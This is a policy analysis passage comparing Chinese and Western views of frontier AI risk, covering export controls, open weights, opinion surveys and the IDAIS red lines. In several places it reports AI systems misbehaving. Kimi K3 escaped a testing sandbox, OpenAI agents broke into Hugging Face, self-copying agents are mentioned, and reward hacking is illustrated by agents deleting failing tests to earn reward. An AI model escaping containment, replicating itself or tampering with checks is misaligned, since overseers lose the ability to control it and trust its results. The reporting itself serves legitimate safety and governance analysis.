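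4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators find out what went wrong without looking for someone to punish, because engineers who fear punishment will hide their mistakes. The company then changes its thresholds and rehearses for the next incident.

Frontier safety policies apply mainly in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. The policies address disasters that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

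The proposal has a political advantage, because officials who think a runaway AI is decades away can still accept a rule that takes effect only if a model passes a certain test. The rule would also apply during development, when most of China's binding duties currently do not.

The analogy with natural disasters is weaker for choosing thresholds. Seismologists have records of thousands of earthquakes, but nobody has seen an AI take over a power grid, so nobody can work out which test result would have given a warning. The third phase also assumes that the developer can still withdraw the model. A company that has published the weights can close its own service, but it cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers.

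### Restraint and safety work in 2026

Z.ai faced this problem in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. It announced the model but delayed publishing the weights because of the cyber risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and in widely used VMware and Apache software. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, the model completed 34.5% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.5% for Claude Fable 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

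Delaying a model's release gives defenders a head start. Z.ai began a programme that lets maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code. If the model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use, the maintainers can fix the flaw before criminals have their own copy of the model. The delay helps most if it is long enough for hospitals to install the fix, which often takes them months.

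The delay is some of the best evidence that a Chinese company takes a frontier risk seriously, because Z.ai stood to lose money and attention in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks. But Z.ai seems to have worried about what people would do with GLM-5.3, not what the model might do by itself. The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people modify the model after release.

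Other companies' measures are harder to assess. Concordia AI reported on 29 October that Moonshot's Kimi "curbs cyber offense". Moonshot can enforce such a limit on its own website, where it sees users' requests, but not on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

In mid-October, Concordia AI also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by agents. Reward hacking means that a model scores well in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. For example, an agent rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests can earn the reward by fixing the code or by deleting the tests that fail. If deleting the tests is easier, training will reinforce it, and the agent may learn more generally to tamper with whatever people use to check it.

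Reward hacking is therefore closely related to loss of control. But DeepSeek would have a reason to work on it even without any concern about runaway AI, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that deletes failing tests. The work is thus weak evidence that the company is concerned about catastrophes. It may still be more dependable than a safety promise, since DeepSeek loses business if it stops.

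ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is probably less significant than it sounds. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and the video app Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department reportedly grew out of a data team, and the only work TechNode lists is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments with flawed data suggest that cleaner data can make a model safer, but a company needs clean data to build a good model anyway. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reported in October that ByteDance was expanding its AI safety testing, which is a better sign.

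### The dispute over open weights

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which makes open release the hardest test of their approach to safety. One argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can run any test on a model as often as they like, and look at what happens inside the network when it gives a false answer. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that companies usually keep the training data and training code private. A researcher may therefore discover that a model deceives people but be unable to find out what in its training caused this.

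Open models can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 did after the Hugging Face intrusion. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it argued more generally that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs an "open shield". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, credits them with supporting research and bringing powerful tools to more people. A clinic with little money could run one on its own computers without sending patient records abroad.

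Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release brings start-ups attention from investors and talented engineers. It also suits companies with too few chips to serve millions of users while training their next model, because others can run the released one. The Chinese state gains goodwill abroad and puts pressure on American companies' prices. These reasons are unrelated to safety and would give companies a strong incentive to play down the dangers.

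The main argument against open weights, which *Beyond the Binary* also presents, is that developers cannot withdraw a model after release, even if users remove its safeguards. Criminals already use open tools. In a passage that ChinAI quotes, CAICT warned that open-source ecosystems make misuse easier, citing KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025.

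Kimi K3 shows how misuse and autonomous behaviour can combine. In early August 2026, it escaped a test environment through a network misconfiguration, according to RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026). The US firm Frontier Security ran the test using software developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that the firm's researchers considered the incident potentially more harmful because "adversarial actors" could use a publicly available model.

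Much of the dispute depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. If the best open model is a year behind, defenders have a year to prepare, for example by fixing flaws that closed models can already find, before criminals can download a model that is equally capable. They don't have that time if the open model is itself among the best. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety. The gap has already closed for a time in one field. Within a day of its release in July, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models that build web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

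Outside testers also have little time. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. That left eleven days in which a serious finding could still have persuaded Moonshot to keep the weights private.

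### What officials and scholars say about open models

Chinese officials want the benefits of open release and have become more candid about its risks. In a July 2026 speech, Xi encouraged open-source development but also warned about the pace of AI. TC260 warned about open models in September. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may respond with "tiered governance" (分级管理). Under such a system, a small translation model might need no approval, while a model that can hack into banks would face strict conditions.

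Some scholars want to protect openness. Zhu and colleagues, including employees of DeepSeek and Alibaba, wrote in *Science* that exemptions for open-source AI are one of the six pillars of Chinese regulation. They credited the system with creating an "innovation- and openness-friendly institutional environment", but also called for a single AI law to make the rules clearer. DeepSeek and Alibaba benefit from the exemptions, so their employees have a reason to approve of the system.

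Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. A group of legal scholars also put forward its own unofficial proposal.

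### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list. Of these, 23 concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

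A large model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten by some recognised measure. The controls would cover its weights, source code, design and the methods for training it efficiently.

The size condition matters most at present. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ calculations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. A model can be above one limit and far below the other because many Chinese companies use a design in which only a small part of the network works on each piece of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for every piece of text, or token. An imaginary model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a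 time, might train on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²⁵

This is less than a fifth of the compute limit, although the model is big enough to need a licence.

The top-ten condition suggests that the ministries want to protect valuable technology as well as prevent harm. Possible measures for the ranking include how often people use a model, how efficiently it was trained and how safe it is. A model could therefore need an export licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and those on hacking tools and sensitive training data are mainly meant to protect state security.

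The ministry gives safety as its first reason. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warns that terrorists or other malicious groups could attack critical infrastructure with AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself. The rules are supposed to keep AI under human control. Some details fit this aim. According to Colville, the banned category covers AI that is highly successful at carrying out cyberattacks, escaping sandboxes or replicating itself. Chinese researchers and TC260 have warned about such abilities for years, and the abilities now appear in a draft with legal force behind it. The draft would stop companies from sending such technology abroad, but not from building it in China.

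What a company has to do with a restricted model depends on how it makes the model available. IT Home's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reprints the ministry's explanation, which distinguishes these cases:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app or an online connection | No technology export licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
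| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence available |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

The ministry promises that automatic licences will let companies export almost as soon as they report. Colville notes that no procedure exists yet for issuing such licences for technology, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A wait that long would hardly hurt an open-source company. Concordia AI likewise concluded that the controls are "not the end of open weight". The ban on dangerous cyber technology could have more effect if it applied to general-purpose models with dangerous cyber capabilities, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal observe that the classification may depend on whether a system is mainly intended for sensitive targets.

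Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register exports. According to IT Home, a state broadcaster's social media account announced six days later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The draft rules may have sped up some releases, since ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final rules arrive. That would be bad for safety, because companies in a hurry have less time for testing.

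Critics worry more about uncertainty and state power. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size limit could soon affect many more models, because Alibaba plans some with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Colville warns that even if the ministries approve everything at first, they could later use the licences to delay or block releases.

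The ministries could use the same power for safety by asking for the results of dangerous-capability tests before they approve the release of a model's weights. Their explanation of the automatic licence does not mention this condition. On 17 November, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the additions to the list as a draft, with only the duty to register in force.

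## Studies that compare Chinese and Western views

Experts in China and the West name many of the same dangers from advanced AI, including loss of control. Researchers who compare the two have learned much less about how likely each side thinks these dangers are, because public statements rarely include probabilities. Some of the best-known comparisons also date from 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and changed American AI policy.

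### Comparisons of statements and documents

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements about the most powerful forms of AI. They first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, then for terms they found in the results, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized officials and academics who advise them. For the US, they focused on policymakers and on testimony to bodies such as Congress.

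They found people in both countries who worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control. Their Chinese examples include the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues and a 2020 warning by Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University. Fang wrote that AI systems might harm people if the systems came to defend a "right to survive". Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium.

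This method can show that such fears exist in both countries, but not how common they are. Suppose that 5 out of 100 Chinese professors and 50 out of 100 American ones expect an intelligence explosion. A search for quotable statements would find several in each country, and the two lists would look similar. Wasil and Durgin did not try to be comprehensive. They looked only for people who acknowledged extreme risks and left out the debate about whether those risks are plausible. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear existential risks as an influential minority.

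*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards and company papers. The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024 and marked 430 passages that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed the cases where their judgments differed.

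| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting many groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, decisions nobody can explain | Testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data or computing power |

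The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities combines topics with very different levels of agreement. Chinese and US views were fairly close on chemical and biological weapons. On AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades oversight, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China but far more in the United States.

The two sides often meant different things when they mentioned the same danger. CAICT listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much more a terrorist could do with AI than with the internet alone. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's description of a poison might fail the Chinese test, although it adds almost no danger by the American standard.

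The choice of documents also affects the results. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, while nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, so the study partly compares the Biden White House with firms like Alibaba and Tencent. Trump has since revoked Biden's order, and Vice President JD Vance has said that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that other American policies, such as export controls on chips, have changed less.

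### Carnegie's argument and what followed

In August 2024 Sheehan argued in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment that evidence was mounting that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks. He traced how these concerns moved from scientists to the party leadership. An expert committee of the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always be under human control, and Xi repeated the demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In the same period Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, began to speak about AI safety more often and more urgently.

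The order of events makes it plausible that scientists influenced the leadership, but officials could also have adopted the phrase because it suited their older interest in controlling technology. Sheehan reported mixed signals. After the party called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, an official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but none of the extreme risks. An article in the People's Daily then called for research into "frontier safety technology".

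Later Carnegie publications treat Chinese concern as real but limited. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, though it noted that safety came second to economic growth. A year later, Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He recommends that the two countries act on their shared concern through "AI safety in parallel", in which each makes its own AI safer out of self-interest and shares some of its methods.

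Sheehan also suggests judging the other side by whether its officials can explain in detail how to test for a risk, because their saying that China takes it "very seriously" proves nothing. An official who can explain this has evidently thought about the risk, though Sheehan admits that such knowledge doesn't guarantee action.

In the DigiChina forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese views changed because the country's models improved. In her account, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that these models are close to the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns. Her explanation fits the timing, but it doesn't establish how much of the change is conviction rather than marketing.

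### Surveys with Chinese respondents

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, has the most recent figures on the Chinese public. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement put to Chinese respondents | Average | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help humanity respond to threats to its survival | 5.14 | 933 |
| Uncontrolled AI development may threaten human survival | 4.89 | 945 |
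| AI may replace many jobs and cause unemployment | 4.67 | 957 |
| As AI comes to dominate decisions, we may lose control of our lives | 4.20 | 938 |

On average, respondents agreed slightly that AI might threaten human survival, and a little more strongly that it would help against such threats. The first result is hard to interpret because "uncontrolled AI development" (不受控制的人工智能发展) could mean an unregulated industry or a machine that nobody can stop. The last statement in the table is about people's control over their own lives and does not use 失控, the usual word for loss of control.

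Some of the survey's questions also suited China poorly. Two were about whether AI would help political parties communicate with voters and whether it would help parties manipulate them. Each got fewer answers than any other question in its group, perhaps because China has no competitive national elections.

Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* covers a much smaller but more influential group. He asked roughly 12 Chinese AI policy specialists to rank a list of risks by how much each worried them over the next decade. In early 2024 they ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. In early 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific". A low rank also doesn't mean that someone dismisses a risk, since a person can worry about extinction but worry more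 about unemployment because it seems much more certain.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), an interview study, did not use a random sample either. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community said doubt about an intelligence explosion was widespread there. A professor from China said people there think it is "years ahead" and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". This is second-hand evidence about a large group, but it is consistent with what foreign analysts have said about these companies.

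An older survey of Chinese students, published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2024, avoided some wording problems by reusing the questions from an American poll. In that poll, 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about the effects of AI. The Chinese students were also mostly unconcerned, though less so than the Americans. The comparison is still imperfect because students are younger and better educated than the average adult.

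About 85% of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. This was the survey's clearest result, but agreement is also the safest answer in a country where criticising the government can be dangerous. Censorship also affects which opinions people form in the first place. Chinese readers of the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, often read versions that left out the parts about China. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a poll asking whether people worry about AI *anquan* would combine fears of fraud, stolen data and AI escaping human control in a single number.

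### How probable is loss of control?

No study gives comparable probabilities for the two countries. The Chinese statements that Wasil and Durgin quote don't include any probabilities, and CAICT rated the escape of an AGI as unlikely in the near term without giving a percentage. The public survey doesn't provide them either, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 5 can both agree that AI "may" threaten human survival.

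Western experts estimate AI risk in numbers more readily than Chinese experts do, but their views vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to ETV Bharat. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The respondents were chosen because they had published AI papers, so the results reflect opinion in the research field rather than in the West. President Trump, by contrast, compared concerns about AI to a "global warming scam".

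These figures estimate the risk of extinction, not the risk of losing control more generally. People could briefly lose control of an agent without anyone dying, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese and American experts who disagree about extinction might therefore agree closely on how often smaller incidents will occur, but nobody seems to have asked them.

### Is an intelligence explosion a planning assumption?

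Many people at the leading American AI companies now plan for AI that speeds up its own development. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry.

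American developers have also begun to measure how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies assessed their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

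A share of 26% is far from an intelligence explosion. If AI could instantly do 26 days of work on a 100-day research project, the project would still take 74 days, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90%, the project would take 10 days and research would go ten times as fast. Most of the possible speedup comes from automating the last part of the work, so the companies have good reason to watch the trend even though the present effect is modest.

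The Chinese evidence is mixed. TC260 wrote in the preface to Framework 3.0 that self-improvement had already begun, and Chinese researchers have published a plan for achieving it. Z.ai has promised investors a "fully self-training system". But no Chinese company has published a measure comparable to Anthropic's, and the interviews suggest that many Chinese researchers don't expect an intelligence explosion.

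Several of the European researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, particularly from Germany and Britain, were just as sceptical as Chinese researchers. One doctoral student contrasted the Europeans' attitude with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". On this question, some European researchers may have more in common with Chinese researchers than with those in Silicon Valley.

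### Who should test the models?

Amodei wants evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies, where they could examine models that are still being trained or are used only for the company's own research. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, lets it write code for the next model in April and releases it to the public in June. An embedded evaluator could warn of a danger in March, whereas an inspector who checks only public products would not see the model until shortly before June.

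The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed embedded monitors. Its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors and anticipate that evaluation bodies and security researchers will test open models. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar attitude in the 2024 documents. American companies promised outside testing because independent testers might find problems the developer had missed. Alibaba suggested a neutral third party for companies that could not do the evaluation themselves.

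China gives the state a stronger role before a public launch than the United States does. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's mandatory registration and testing, though not from its restrictions on speech. An American company may thus have more outside experts examining its models, while a Chinese competitor has to satisfy an official who can keep its product off the market.

Western governments differ on testing as well. The European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York call for large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding European law. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to the Center for American Progress, while the Trump administration keeps its voluntary framework for frontier models secret.

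Zhang and colleagues see global convergence on published safety policies with capability thresholds. For China this is still more of a recommendation than a finding, because the three Chinese companies that promised such policies had not published them. Countries can also use demands for outside scrutiny against each other. In late August 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV asked in a post why Washington wanted China to disclose risks before Washington itself had investigated companies like Anthropic and subjected them to third-party audits.

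### Should development slow?

"Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not specify how, and pacing could mean a temporary halt, a limit on computing power or a rule that safety tests must keep up with training. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace across the industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist supported slowing down as needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that progress "should be slower".

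Asked about the American warnings on 15 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had noted recent remarks "by some in the US AI industry", ETV Bharat reports. He said the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and adjust regulation. He added that China gives equal weight to development and security, and cited Framework 3.0, which had come out the day before. He also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

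Guo thus accepted that AI could get out of control but did not call for slower development. His reply was milder than the ministry's earlier dismissal of such proposals as "fearmongering", though the policy may not have changed. There are domestic reasons for this position. Sheehan noted in 2024 that Chinese policy advisers often repeat the party's phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Zeng Yi has advised slowing down a little, which shows that a Chinese scientist can disagree in public, but his view is not government policy.

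The American government doesn't want to slow down AI development either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A week later Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The sharpest disagreement about slowing down is between American AI companies and their own government, whose position is closer to Beijing's than to theirs.

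### Does "safety" mean the same thing?

Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI are prominent advocates of the view that China and the West share a problem. The introduction to their 2024 interview for the Carnegie Council, also titled *The State of AI Safety in China*, describes the Chinese government and AI community as "well-aware of the risks" and international coordination as "quite possible". In the moderate version of this view, Chinese and Western experts largely agree about the dangers but describe and prioritize them differently. Siddiqui and colleagues' results fit this version quite well.

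The China Media Project thinks this view underestimates the party's political aims. It criticised Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for finding a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers in the industry pledge of December 2024. It also criticised Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for writing that China cares about the same safety risks. The companies that signed the pledge must satisfy a regulator whose first concern is political content.

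To illustrate this, it asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised government projects. The test shows how thoroughly political control shapes Chinese products, but it reveals little about what their engineers think of runaway AI, because companies must follow the censorship rules regardless of their engineers' fears.

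Other critics agree that control is central. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) analyses AI safety in China as a form of political control and examines how Chinese models censor sensitive images. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) warns that Chinese models carry these controls abroad as more people adopt them. Some Western writers define catastrophic risk to include AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion. By that definition, the China Media Project argues, a model that follows Chinese safety rules perfectly could make a catastrophe more likely.

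Xi's speech of July 2026 is a good test because both sides can cite the same passage as support. In that passage, he called for AI to be "secure and controllable", asked people to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

"Secure and controllable" fits the China Media Project's reading, since party leaders have long used similar language about national security. The word "inherent", used of risks, seems to support the other side but can't settle what Xi had in mind. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, suggests in the DigiChina forum that the phrase could show concern about flaws in the design of models. But two months later TC260 put American-style export controls in the same category as models that deceive their testers. OhmyNews concludes from the Framework that Americans fear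 technology escaping from people, while China fears it escaping from the order of state and society.

"Human control" may also include preserving human judgment. Arcesati points to an essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, that seems to extend the idea this way. In that sense, a school would lose human control if its pupils let AI do all their thinking, even if every model obeyed its instructions. This concern is separate from both censorship and machines that resist shutdown.

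The passage fits the moderate version of Tse's view better than the claim that both countries mean the same thing by "safety". The China Media Project's objection shows that Xi's concern is part of a much larger programme, but not that it is false, because his later line about guarding against loss of control is hard to explain as censorship. British and Chinese testers could probably agree on how to check whether a model resists shutdown. They would find it harder to accept each other's certificates of "safety", because a model that answers accurately about Taiwan's democratisation might fail the Chinese test after passing the British one.

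## Dialogue among scientists, institutes and international bodies

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much more specific limits for advanced AI than their governments have. Since 2023, some of China's most senior computer scientists have signed joint statements on the risk of human extinction from AI, on things AI should never do and on ways to verify compliance. The Chinese government has put more of its diplomatic effort into the United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai, whose members are mostly developing countries that want access to AI.

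### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which a small group of scientists and policy experts agree on a public statement. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University as one of the main conveners. Western participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who, like Yao, have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Participants in the first meeting, held near Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated global action against "uncontrolled frontier AI development".

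The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five red lines:

- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help.
- **Power-seeking.** No system should unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out seriously harmful attacks by itself.
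- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The rule on deception supports the other four, because no test is reliable if a model can fake its results. The rule on improvement targets the loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Like the later "four no's", it works only if the person who approves a new version understands that version.

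Nine months later, the Fudan University team reported self-copying agents that may have broken the rule on replication, depending on whether an instruction to replicate counts as approval and help. If they did, the rule forbids models that many people already have on their own computers.

The third group met in Venice in September 2024 and turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to prepare for emergencies, adopt a "Safety Assurance Framework" and support independent research on verification. The framework would require developers to show their own government that a system will not cross the red lines, so regulators would not have to prove that it is dangerous. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes an international body that would at first coordinate this work and could later set standards for verification.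 Countries could deny market access to developers that do not comply.

Verification is the hardest part. If China and the United States both promised that no laboratory would let a model rewrite its own training code unsupervised, inspectors from either country couldn't check the code of a laboratory in the other without also learning its trade secrets. Evaluators from a third country could instead run an agreed test on the laboratory's own machines and report only whether the model passed. Nobody has shown that such a test would catch a laboratory that hides a second model, which is why the statement asks for research.

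Trade penalties would also be difficult. TC260 already lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, and Beijing would probably see a safety rule that closed Western markets to Chinese models as another such risk.

The fourth group, including Hinton and Yao, met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. In their statement, the participants said that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for specific, verifiable red lines that take account of both a system's abilities and its tendencies. Considering tendencies largely solves the problem with the rule on replication, because it distinguishes a model that copies itself only on request from one that does so to avoid being switched off. The participants also wanted outside evaluation of powerful models before release and more research on systems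 that are safe by design. As of March 2026, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* listed no later meeting.

The statements are not binding, and the participants signed as individuals. But the Chinese signatories are close to the country's leadership. Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter, and Xue Lan, who signed two of the first three statements, advises the State Council. They also give warnings outside meetings with foreigners. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said of humanity, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

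Ideas have travelled in both directions. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. The Venice statement used the same phrase in its title two months later. In the other direction, TC260's first Framework included self-copying and power-seeking six months after the Beijing meeting, and Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested models for self-replication and deception. The meetings may have contributed to this work, but Western laboratories were also publishing on these dangers, and Chinese drafters could have read their publications.

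### CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the summit at Bletchley Park. At a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese counterpart. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some set up websites that presented them as China's institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

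CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which all already worked on AI safety or policy. The China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry, is the surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. Forming a network also spared the government from choosing a winner among the competing groups. Tsinghua is clearly at the centre, since CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there.

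Its main job is to represent China abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced it to English-speaking readers as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. She said it had government support, but it is unclear which part of the government supports it. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. In mid-2025 its website was available only in English.

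The British institute started with about £50 million a year, has more than 100 full-time staff and tests frontier models itself. In mid-2025, by contrast, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Some of its members do, but they did so before it existed. Foreign officials now have a contact in China for discussing dangerous results, but that contact can't order a test or delay a release.

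The initiative CnAISDA presented in Paris is more ambitious than the organisation itself. It calls for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, a global panel of experts to identify and assess risks, and more spending on safety research. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警). The difference matters because a threshold commits people to act at a point they chose beforehand, whereas officials can issue a warning whenever they think it is time.

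The initiative also says the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. That is hard to combine with the open release of weights, which Fu defended the same week, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find.

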